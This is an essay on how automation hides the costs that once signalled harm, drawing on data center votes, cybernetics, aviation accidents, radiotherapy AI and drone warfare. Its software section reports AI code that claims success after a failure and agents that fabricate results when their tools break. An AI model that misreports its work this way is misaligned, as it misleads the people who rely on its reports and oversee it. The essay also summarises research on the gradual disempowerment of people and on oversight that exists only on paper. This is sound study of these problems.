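# Harm signals that disappear when AI absorbs the costs people used to notice

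## How felt costs tell a society that something is wrong

Many harms come to public attention because somebody feels a cost. A household opens a higher electricity bill, a customer finds an error in an account, a clerk stays late to clear a backlog, or a family buries a soldier. Each of these is a harm signal, an observable event from which other people can infer that harm is occurring. The burden behind it, whether danger, distress, effort, delay or money, is a felt cost if the person who bears it notices it at the time. Cost absorption occurs when an automated system takes over a burden that a person used to feel. Sometimes this ends the harm as well, but sometimes the harm continues and the people who would have reported it no longer have anything to report.

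The signal worked recently when Americans voted on data centers, the warehouses of computer servers that run AI systems. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Five of the approved measures were complete bans and twelve were partial bans. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

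The voters' reasons for opposing data centers were mostly things a person can notice at home. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds air pollution and utility bills, and quotes an organizer in northern Florida who heard about bills and data centers at almost every door he knocked on.

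### The reporting chain

A result like this depends on a chain of steps. A harm occurs, such as a facility straining the local grid or drawing down the water supply. Someone feels a cost from it and has voice, meaning the ability to object. A channel carries the objection to somebody with power, and an institution responds.

The data center case shows each step. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) described crowds of angry residents at town board meetings that few people used to attend. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures planned for 2026 as of late September, 31 of them put on the ballot by citizens' petitions. The response went beyond ballot measures. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were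 on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Public opposition had already affected developers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of the year, by the count of a monitoring project called Data Center Watch.

However, only 8 percent of people live near a data center, according to the same June article, so most opponents cannot have been objecting to noise they had heard themselves. Some pay higher electricity bills, which Mahoney attributes partly to data centers across the whole country. Others had read about fights in other towns and wanted to prevent harm that had not yet reached them. The votes therefore reflected costs people had felt, harms they expected and, no doubt, plain dislike of the industry. A harm signal can spread well beyond the people who first felt the cost, and it normally picks up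 other motives as it spreads.

### Exit and voice

The term voice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In a 1970 book, he wrote that dissatisfied people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. In a later essay of the same title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) compared what an organization learns from each. A complaint gives details about what went wrong, while a silent departure gives almost none and may not even reveal that anyone is unhappy. His example was a market in which every supplier is equally bad. Unhappy customers move from firm to firm, each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and no manager sees a problem in the sales figures.

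Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. It also invites free riding, because everyone in town benefits from a successful campaign, including those who stayed home. Hirschman therefore warned that people who seem apathetic often care strongly but expect somebody else to do the work, so many people can be aggrieved even when few complain. But he also noticed that some people find taking part rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. They will protest against a food that makes people ill, whereas they would just stop buying one that tasted worse.

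On this account, data centers are unusually likely to provoke voice, because they affect water and air, which are public matters, and because a homeowner can exit only by selling the house. Many harms have neither feature, so they are unlikely to produce a response on the scale of 41 ballot measures.

Exit and voice both begin with dissatisfaction. When AI absorbs a burden and people no longer feel it, they have no reason to leave or complain because of it. Managers who track both departures and complaints will therefore see nothing unusual.

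### The arithmetic of reports

A simple product gives the number of reports that come out of the chain:

reports = harmful events × share felt by someone able to report × share of those people who do report

Suppose 10,000 harmful events occur in a year. In half of them, someone who could report the harm feels it, and one in ten of those people reports it, which gives 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 500 reports. Now suppose an automated system takes over most of the burden. Harmful events double to 20,000, but the share that people feel drops to 5%, so reports fall to 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 100.

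An official who reads only the complaint file sees what looks like an 80 percent improvement. If she assumes that one harmful event in twenty still leads to a report, she will estimate 2,000 events, a tenth of the true number. She can't discover the error from the file, because the same 100 reports would have arrived if harm had fallen to 2,000 events and people had gone on noticing and reporting it as before.

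| Situation | Harmful events | Felt share | Reporting share | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Harm removed | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Signal removed | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 |

The formula is simplified. It allows only one report per event and leaves out reports with no harm behind them, which real complaint files always contain. It still shows why a falling count is ambiguous.

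### Telling a harm removed from a signal removed

Complaint records alone can't show whether a harm has become less common or is just being reported less. The most direct outside evidence is an estimate of prevalence, the share of all cases in which the harm occurs. Investigators can estimate it by examining a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone complained. If prevalence fell along with the reports, the harm shrank.

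Another approach is to test the chain itself. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) discusses workplaces where people review AI output and approve nearly all of it unchanged. The AI may be very good, or the reviewers may no longer be checking properly, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. One indicator the paper proposes is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. In the example above, an investigator could plant 1,000 errors that resemble the real ones. Before cost absorption, about 50 of them are reported. Afterward, about 5 are. Dividing the 100 genuine reports by this new rate of 0.005 gives the true figure of 20,000. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and reviewers who know about the test will behave differently.

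When complaints stop, it also helps to ask what changed, because an absorbed cost may have been the only thing drawing attention to a different harm. If a data center operator replaces loud cooling fans with quiet ones, complaints about noise stop because the noise has stopped. If the operator instead pays its neighbors' higher electricity bills, complaints about bills stop too, and the neighbors are better off. But the facility draws as much water as before, and the people who would have learned about the water at a town meeting about their bills stay home.

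Signals can disappear in several ways. An automated system can replace the person who would have been harmed, as when a remotely piloted aircraft flies with no crew aboard to be killed. Automatic correction can mask a problem by keeping the visible result normal while the underlying fault grows. A person can keep paying a cost without noticing it because the money leaves an account automatically. All of these lower the felt share in the formula. Deleting records affects a later stage, the channel, because people felt the harm and reported it but no one can now find the report. Complaints that take little effort to produce raise the count instead. When anyone can produce a hundred grievances in a minute, officials can no longer judge from the volume how much harm people have suffered.

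### A detector that was always biased

A serious objection to worrying about any of this is that felt costs were never a fair detector of harm, because they register the troubles of people who can make themselves heard. Foreign civilians cannot vote in the country whose aircraft bomb them, and poor people often lack the time and money to object. A slow harm, such as a falling water table, may never get bad enough on any one day to make someone complain. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to Hirschman's ideas, notes that some people can neither leave nor speak up, and that speaking up is often more stressful and expensive than leaving.

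In Hirschman's example of public schools, as Lowenstein (2025) retells it, affluent families respond to a failing public school by moving their children to private ones. The parents who remain attend board meetings and write letters, but the school has lost its most influential critics just when it needed them. The history of opposition to data centers is similarly uneven. By Mahoney's account, facilities are more likely to stand in communities of color, and the national opposition has its roots in Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a facility belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Those residents felt the cost and used their voice, but the wave of ballot victories came later and in other places.

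Suppose a well-connected district has 1,000 harmful events and its residents report one in five, while a poor district has 9,000 and its residents report one in a hundred. Officials receive 200 reports from the well-connected district and 90 from the poor one, so they send inspectors to the well-connected district even though the poor one has nine times as many harmful events.

Much of the objection is right. A low complaint count before automation did not prove that harm was low, and a well-designed measurement could detect harm better than complaints did. Some felt costs, especially physical danger, are so bad that nobody should preserve them for the information they provide.

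Losing felt costs can still do harm, even though they are a biased signal. A detector with a steady bias can register change. If the poor district always reports one event in a hundred, a doubling of its reports is worth investigating. Cost absorption changes the reporting rate, so a change in the number of reports no longer reliably indicates a change in harm. People with voice also report harms that they share with others. If an automated system takes over the burdens of the well-connected district alone, 200 of the 290 reports disappear, although at least nine tenths of the harm remains. The school example follows the same pattern, with private tuition in place of the automated system. The bias of felt costs is a reason to build a better signal before they disappear.

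### Two recent statements of the worry

Even if people keep feeling costs and objecting to them, institutions can become less responsive to those objections. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because people explicitly influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have an implicit influence, which the paper suggests may matter more, because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, so a government takes a risk if it mistreats the population from which it recruits them.

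Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems supplied a government's revenue, administration and force, the government would lose much of its reason to heed its citizens. The nearest existing parallel they offer is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes and can be more independent of the people it governs. They add that citizens' loss of influence might be hard to notice, because it could coincide with economic growth and efficient public services. Elections would continue, but their results would affect policy less and less.

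The data center votes bear on only half of this. America's largest technology companies have allocated a record $725 billion to capital spending this year, most of it for data centers, according to Fortune's June article, yet small towns have stopped some of the building. The explicit route clearly still has some force in 2026. But the law gave residents of these towns the decision, and officials still depended on them for votes and taxes. The votes don't show how officials would behave without that dependence. The rentier comparison is only suggestive, since oil states differ from other states in many ways besides their source of income. Kulveit and colleagues treat detecting and measuring disempowerment as work still to do, and they concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

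Kasneci and Kasneci, of the Technical University of Munich, focus on the start of the chain, where somebody has to notice that something went wrong. In an article published in July 2026, they argue that the most serious failures of AI systems weaken the people and procedures that would have caught the error. When a tool is usually right, its users check it less, and their reliance on it grows faster than its reliability justifies. Kasneci and Kasneci call this gap "calibration debt". A severe failure might close the gap, but such failures may be too rare to do so. Meanwhile, the organization keeps a human reviewer who still signs the form but lacks the time, evidence or authority to object, which they call "fictional human oversight". In the formula's terms, the felt share has collapsed while the number of people nominally able to report stays the same.

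Kasneci and Kasneci have some evidence for parts of this argument. They cite user studies in which people often accepted incorrect advice from AI systems, and adding explanations did not reliably prevent this. These studies don't show how often real organizations have lost the ability to notice errors. Kasneci and Kasneci describe their article as a perspective, not a study of prevalence, and present their graph of growing reliance as schematic. They also warn that some of the findings they cite come from simulated or adversarial settings.

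Both works are arguments, and neither measures the loss it describes. Kasneci and Kasneci's claim is easier to test. A hospital or bank could plant errors in its own workflow before and after it adopted an AI system, and find out within months whether its staff had stopped catching them.

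## Why automatic correction hides the problem it corrects

Reviewers who have stopped checking an AI tool's work could still catch its errors by looking harder. But when a machine masks a problem by correcting the result before anyone sees it, even an attentive observer will find nothing wrong in the result itself. The evidence is in the control effort, which is how hard an automatic system such as a thermostat or autopilot is working to keep the result normal. Most people have no reason to check it.

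### The two water baths

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) explained why this happens. He described regulation as a chain with three parts. Disturbances, such as a cold draft or a cold object dropped into a tank of warm water, come from outside. An essential variable, such as the water's temperature, has to stay within limits. A regulator stands between them and reduces the effect of the disturbances on the essential variable. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can take, and he argued that a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variable.

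Ashby illustrated this with a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. Bath A's temperature changes when heat or cold reaches it, so its record gives some idea of what happened that day. Bath B's temperature stays so steady that nobody could work this out from its record, which is why B is the better bath. Ashby made the same point about an autopilot whose passengers cannot tell whether the air is gusty, and about a skilled provider whose family gets through hard times without realizing that anything unusual has happened. Like the provider, an automated system that absorbs costs keeps the public from noticing them.

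Information about the disturbance can still survive in the actions that correct it. A tortoise's shell stops blows passively, but a fencer without armor has to watch his opponent and answer each thrust. His blood volume stays normal, while his movements closely follow the attack. Bath B's heater likewise works harder when cold arrives, so a log of its power use would show the disturbances missing from the temperature record.

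### The law of requisite variety

Ashby also proved a limit on what any regulator can do. He modeled regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance sets the row, the regulator selects a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

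Suppose there are nine disturbances and three responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column, so the regulator can obtain it in at most three rows. To cover all nine rows it must accept at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With each variety measured as a logarithm, this becomes

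V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. It is a fact about tables, so better materials or electronics can't get around it. But it applies only if the regulator knows the disturbance before it responds and the condition about repeated outcomes holds. That condition often fails in practice. For example, a tank with thick walls hardly cools in a light draft, whatever its heater does. Ashby allowed for such buffering by subtracting a further constant, K, from the right-hand side. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), Heylighen and Joslyn point out that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, leaves out K and is false in general. For example, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its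 random movements.

A second version of the law uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. With R for the regulator's actions, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about those actions that remains once the disturbance is known,

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Under perfect regulation E never changes, so H(E) is zero. Rearranging the formula then gives H(R) − H(R|D) ≥ H(D). The left side is the information that the regulator's actions carry about the disturbance, which cannot exceed H(D), so it must equal H(D). An observer therefore learns nothing about the disturbance from the protected variable alone, but can reconstruct it completely from the regulator's actions if they know how the regulator responds. With buffering, the regulator's actions are only guaranteed to carry at least H(D) − K of information about the disturbance, because whatever the buffer absorbs may not show up in either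 the protected variable or the regulator's actions.

### Thirty days of a growing fault

Suppose a fault pushes a result up by one unit a day, and a regulator cancels it exactly. On day 30, the result reads 0 and the regulator's correction reads 30. If the regulator fails that day, the result jumps to 30. Without the regulator, the result would have read 5 on day 5, and someone who noticed that deviation would have had 25 days to act before it reached 30.

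A regulator can also run out of range. If the one in this example can cancel at most 30 units, the result reads 1 on day 31. An operator sees what looks like a small new fault, but the real fault is 31 units and the regulator is at its limit. If she switches the regulator off to investigate, the result will read 31.

| Day | Fault | Control effort | Result | Result if the regulator stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
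| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 31 | 31 | 30 (its limit) | 1 | 31 |

People who rely on an automatic regulator may not learn its limit until they reach it. This happened in the crash of 1987 to investors who used portfolio insurance, an automated way of limiting stock losses.

Much of what regulators hide does no damage. A gust pushes an airplane one way and passes, leaving no lasting problem. Hiding a disturbance is dangerous when its effects accumulate, as with a leak or a wearing part, because the longer the correction succeeds, the bigger the problem will be when it ends. Ashby listed both gusts and irregular engine thrust among the disturbances that an autopilot handles, and a passenger could not tell from the smooth flight which of them it was handling.

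### Camouflage in the control room

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. She wrote that operators can identify a sudden breakdown fairly easily, but automatic control can "camouflage" a slower failure by counteracting each change in the plant, so the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should also watch for unusual movements in the variables they control, and that they should fail obviously. She advised against designing machines to degrade gracefully (get gradually worse under strain), a trait engineers often admired in people, because a gradual decline is harder to spot.

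Assigning a person to watch the machine does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a written log was a common remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who does notice trouble is also less prepared to respond. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. Someone summoned by an alarm has no such time and may be out of practice.

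In her short paper, she argues from earlier studies and does not measure how often camouflage leads to accidents. Two years later, a flight recorder captured one instance second by second.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what followed. The outer right engine failed to regain power after a routine throttle change and flamed out about 90 seconds later. With more thrust on the left, the airplane tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left, which moves panels on the wings, but it could not use the rudder.

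| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the airplane |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centered | essentially level |
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

The autopilot used up its whole range in a little over two and a half minutes, while the bank changed by about three degrees, away from the dead engine. Nearly all the information about the growing imbalance was in the wheel position rather than the bank angle, as Ashby's theory would predict.

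The airplane was losing speed, so the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The airplane kept rolling to the right, entered cloud, turned completely over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at about 9,500 feet. Forces of around five times gravity tore off parts of the tail. Everyone survived, though two people suffered serious injuries.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, made the accident well known in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He wrote that the autopilot compensated for a slow loss of engine power until it reached its limit, by which time the crew could not determine the cause and act. But the NTSB record shows that the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer had seen that its gauges were not responding, told the captain that it had flamed out, and tried to restart it. The crew missed how much correction the autopilot was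 applying and how little more it could apply. Boeing's training manual told pilots in this situation to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centered, which would have taken the load off the autopilot. The captain used no rudder before he lost control. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

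### A fuel leak, and a defense of automation

Alongside the accident, Norman described a near miss from a voluntary report filed with NASA in 1987. Shortly after an airplane leveled off at 35,000 feet, its flight engineer noticed that the fuel level in the number 3 tank was dropping, even though he was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The airplane, about 2,000 pounds out of balance, began to roll. The flight engineer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. The autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance, and neither pilot had noticed the turned wheel until the flight engineer mentioned his gauge.

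Norman blamed such events on missing feedback, disagreeing with critics at the time who thought too much automation had taken people "out of the loop". As evidence he cited the 1979 crash of a commuter airplane on Cape Cod, which involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer got no answer when he called out that they were too low, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the silence did not alarm him.

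Norman also imagined a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. On both flights, an engine slowly fails. The autopilot corrects for this without alerting the crew. The first officer would probably remark that he seemed to be correcting more and more, and the captain would start looking for the reason. Norman thought designers leave such remarks out because the machine works perfectly well without them. He considered the automation of his day to be at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over the normal work but unable to handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed.

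The fuel leak supports Norman's claim, since one spoken observation made the captain look at a wheel that had been in front of him all along. Flight 006 fits less well, because that crew had working gauges and a visibly turned wheel, and the first officer told the captain that the speed was falling and then that the airplane was banking right. Norman accepts that the information was available in all three of his cases and that people did not attend to it properly. This makes his claim hard to refute, because any signal that a crew overlooks can be called inadequate feedback afterward. When Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator, the flight engineer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

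The thought experiment also has a weakness, because human colleagues are an unreliable source of feedback too. It depends on a first officer who speaks up and a captain who listens. On Cape Cod the first officer did speak up, but his captain was also the president of the airline and had just hired him, and Norman thought that social pressure discouraged the first officer from doing more. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman planned to formally test the thought experiment, but in 1989 he had only the argument to support it.

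Norman is right that automation does not have to hide anything, but his critics have a point that it does so by default. A pilot who holds the wheel by hand against a failing engine feels the load in her arms, and nobody had to design that signal. When an autopilot takes over the load, she no longer feels it, so somebody has to design a replacement signal. This is easy for a known fault. Norman thought any competent programmer could write a warning for unusual wheel movement, but he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for the next fault, in a different system, without adding to the alarms that crews already found irritating. Operators could publish control effort alongside results, but the simulator rerun suggests that people may overlook it unless it is prominent.

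### Radiotherapy planning

In the aviation cases, automatic correction masked a problem in the machine, but it can also mask a problem in the people who are supposed to take over from it. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed the first 12 months of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients at a hospital group with five sites in North America. Their 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who design the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

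The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures, making planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting," because he less often sensed at once when something in a complex plan was off. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Ehsan and colleagues call the early changes "asymptomatic" because no errors occurred and plan quality stayed within acceptable bounds.

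It is reasonable to call this masking if the skill still matters. The AI keeps plan quality up while the staff's ability to produce or judge a plan without it declines, and the decline would show only when the system failed or handled a case badly. However, making fewer alternative plans may also be a sensible response to a good first draft. Staff tended to trust the system in routine cases but were more careful with unusual ones, and one senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy.

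The study does not establish how much skill anyone lost. Most of the evidence is clinicians' own accounts, some of them given in workshops where they heard one another's worries. Ehsan and colleagues describe no comparison group working without the AI. The closest thing to a test was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists planned without the system and took longer than they used to, but the paper gives no times. To reduce overreliance, the researchers also added a feature during the year that showed clinicians how colleagues had handled similar cases, so they were not observing the AI system alone. A hospital could get a firmer answer by timing and grading manual plans before installing such a system and every few months afterward.

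### Programs that report success after failing

Software can appear to work normally without correcting anything. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a short function that saves data and returns the status "ok". If the save fails, the function writes a warning to a log and returns "ok" anyway. The function is like a cold water bath with a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees.

Parris suspects that AI systems write such code because human raters punish crashes more than wrong answers during training. He built a scanner to detect this kind of code and compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, 1.8 times the human average of 0.242. The comparison does not test his explanation about training, and it counts suspicious patterns, some of which programmers use deliberately. When a language model checked code for the same patterns,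 it reported one for every 44 the scanner reported. Parris attributes the gap to the same tendency to suppress failure, but it could also mean that his scanner flags too much.

Tests might expose hidden failures, but agents often leave error-handling code untested. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), tests missed 81 percent of the lines that agents added inside error-catching blocks in Python and 86 percent in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In Python, tests also missed more than 60 percent of ordinary assignments, so the poor coverage of error handling is partly due to weak testing in general.

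Agents can also hide failures while they work. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that when the files, databases or other tools that AI agents relied on broke, between 6 and 26 percent of runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents mostly reported the failure honestly when a tool refused outright, but fabricated results in up to 38 percent of runs when it returned partial data. Partial failures are the kind Bainbridge worried about, because they give no obvious sign that something is wrong.

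These agents offer a cleaner test of Norman's argument than the cockpit did, because researchers can change the feedback and leave everything else alone. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that adding one sentence to an agent's instructions, naming a failure state it could report, cut dishonest answers about tenfold. Agents that were told a tool had failed reported the failure honestly. Missing feedback does seem to explain most of the problem here, although the machine lacked the feedback rather than a person.

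That remedy requires somebody to know that a failure is possible and to name it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, the agents made the errors themselves and nothing alerted them. After a failed stage, they left the earlier error unnoticed 94.9 percent of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents' effort was a poor indicator of earlier errors. Nine agents using the same coding tool made a median of 4 to 18 percent more tool calls after a failed stage than after a successful one, and the share they spent on testing barely changed. The autopilot turned the wheel further as the imbalance grew because it was responding to the imbalance. An agent that has not detected its error has nothing to respond to, so a supervisor who monitored only its effort would probably miss the error too.

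## Soldiers' deaths and public support for war

A remotely piloted aircraft, or drone, removes one harm signal, the deaths of aircrew, because nobody is aboard. The pilot, who may sit thousands of miles away, is safe, but the people beneath the aircraft are still in danger. Critics of drones fear that voters will pay less attention to a war, and allow more of it, when none of their own soldiers die in it.

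### How support falls as casualties rise

Casualty sensitivity is how far public support for a war falls as a country loses its own soldiers. The political scientist John Mueller described the classic pattern in American opinion during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. As Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, recount, support dropped sharply after the first losses and more slowly later, so it took more and more casualties to produce the same decline. Mueller expressed this with a logarithm:

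support = a − b × log₁₀(casualties)

The constant b is the number of percentage points by which support for a war falls each time casualties grow tenfold. Suppose b is 15. Support then falls 15 points as casualties rise from 100 to 1,000, and another 15 as they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, although the first step takes 900 more casualties and the second takes 9,000. The effect of one more casualty is inversely proportional to the total, so the 100th lowers support about a hundred times as much as the 10,000th. One possible reason is that people who are weakly committed to a war stop supporting it early, and the remaining supporters will tolerate more casualties.

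If the formula is right, drones preserve more public support for a war than the number of lives they save would suggest, because a government that loses no soldiers avoids the early casualties, which reduce support the most.

Casualties and other disappointments both accumulate as a war drags on, so falling support in the polls does not show which of them people are reacting to. James Burk, whose work Walsh and Schulzke review, found that support for the US mission in Somalia had fallen before the 1993 battle in Mogadishu that killed 18 American soldiers. Somalia is the standard example of casualty sensitivity because the United States withdrew after that battle. Burk also found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of a Marine barracks there.

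Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people will accept casualties if they expect to win. In their experiments on a hypothetical intervention in Yemen, moderately good prospects of success kept support up until casualties became fairly high. Gelpi and his coauthors also checked whether people define success as losing few soldiers, since expecting to win would then just mean expecting few casualties. In eight waves of surveys during the Iraq War, fewer than 5 percent of respondents said they judged American progress by the number of US casualties.

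Adam Berinsky doubts that most people weigh a war's costs and prospects. He argues that they follow politicians of their own party, and that public opinion divides when those politicians divide. With James Druckman, he also suggested that Gelpi and his coauthors had cause and effect backward, since people who already support a war may say it is succeeding. Gelpi responded with experiments in which good or bad news from Iraq changed people's opinions, though party loyalty affected their initial opinions. Walsh and Schulzke side mostly with Gelpi. If Berinsky is right, casualties never drove public support for war, so drones should make little difference to it.

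The prospect of casualties can also restrain a government. NATO fought the 1999 Kosovo war without ground troops, hoping to lose no one. This kind of restraint is hard to study in polls, because a war that never starts has no casualty figures, and a government that stays out may have other reasons for doing so. Researchers have therefore used experiments about hypothetical attacks.

### The moral hazard argument

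Moral hazard means taking more risk, or doing more harm, because someone else bears the cost. The term comes from insurance, where a customer with a policy may take less care and the insurer cannot watch him. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied it to drones. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, had a similar worry, that politicians who can "avoid the political consequences of the condolence letter" will take decisions about war less seriously. The argument runs as follows:

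1. Drones let a country attack without putting its own soldiers at risk.
2. Citizens resist an attack less when none of their soldiers are at risk.
3. Leaders use force more readily when they expect less resistance.
4. A country with drones therefore uses force more often, including in cases where it had good alternatives, and foreigners bear most of the cost.

The first premise is true of drone pilots, although a drone campaign may still need bases and people on the ground. But drones differ little from crewed aircraft in this respect, because American crews have also faced little danger from insurgents and terrorists who cannot shoot them down.

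Most of the research is about the second premise, which experiments can test. The third is harder to test because it concerns leaders. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that a small change in opinion would often decide whether a determined government goes to war, and public opinion is only one restraint alongside laws such as the War Powers Resolution. But they also cite evidence that American officials believe the public to be far more averse to casualties than it is. If so, drones might free leaders from a largely imagined restraint, and the third premise could hold even if voters hardly care which weapon their government uses.

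The conclusion also depends on what a drone strike replaces. Fewer people may die if it replaces a ground raid, but the critics have a much better case if it replaces negotiation or no action at all.

### Three American experiments

Walsh and Schulzke tested the effect of casualties by showing a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen to a representative sample of 1,000 US adults and to 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market. They randomly varied whether the United States planned to attack with drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. In the drone version, no American personnel would be at risk. In the aircraft version, the militants probably had no weapons that could attack the planes. Readers then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack".

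All three plans were popular. In the representative sample, after adjustment for party, age and other characteristics, respondents' odds of giving the strongest support were 28 percent lower for the paratrooper plan than for the drone plan. If 40 percent of the drone group chose the top rating, for example, about 32 percent of the paratrooper group would have done so. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower.

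Support for drones and piloted aircraft did not differ significantly in either sample. Removing the pilot from an airplane that the enemy could not shoot down added little to public support, so much of the signal from soldiers' deaths may have disappeared decades earlier, when the United States gained control of the air.

Readers expected more American casualties from a paratrooper attack than from a drone strike, but they thought both were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that concern for soldiers explains why readers supported the drone strike more. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because readers learned about the risk to soldiers from the stories themselves. But in a separate experiment without that information, drones again received more support than ground troops.

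Their next experiment tested whether the purpose of an attack matters. They combined the same three methods with four objectives: killing terrorists, stopping Yemen from firing missiles at oil tankers, defending a friendly government against rebels, and protecting ethnic minorities from Yemen's army. About 300 people read each of the 12 resulting stories. Replacing drones with ground troops lowered the probability of approval by 15 to 20 percentage points for every objective except killing terrorists, where the drop was about half as large.

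The objective of an attack often affected support more than the weapon did. People preferred sending ground troops against terrorists to using drones for any other purpose, and roughly 20 to 40 percent opposed the drone attacks. Walsh and Schulzke therefore think critics exaggerate the political effect of drones. But one result fits the critics' fears rather well. Drones added the most support where Americans saw the least threat to themselves, and those are the attacks a government can most easily do without.

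The third experiment tested directly for moral hazard. Participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants, again using drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Half read that the secretary of defense had found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the other half read that he had found it difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. Walsh and Schulzke reasoned that if drones create moral hazard, people who read about drones should not care much whether good alternatives exist.

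Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack by 10 to 20 percentage points, which Walsh and Schulzke take as evidence against moral hazard. But the alternatives in the story were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops. Readers who preferred these options wanted someone else to do the fighting and did not necessarily want peace.

The experiment was also too small to compare the weapons precisely, since fewer than 400 people read about each one. In the statistical model, good alternatives had an effect of −0.67 for drones and −0.79 for ground troops, each with a standard error of about 0.20. The difference of 0.12 therefore has a standard error of about 0.28, so the experiment could have missed a considerably lower sensitivity to alternatives among readers of the drone story.

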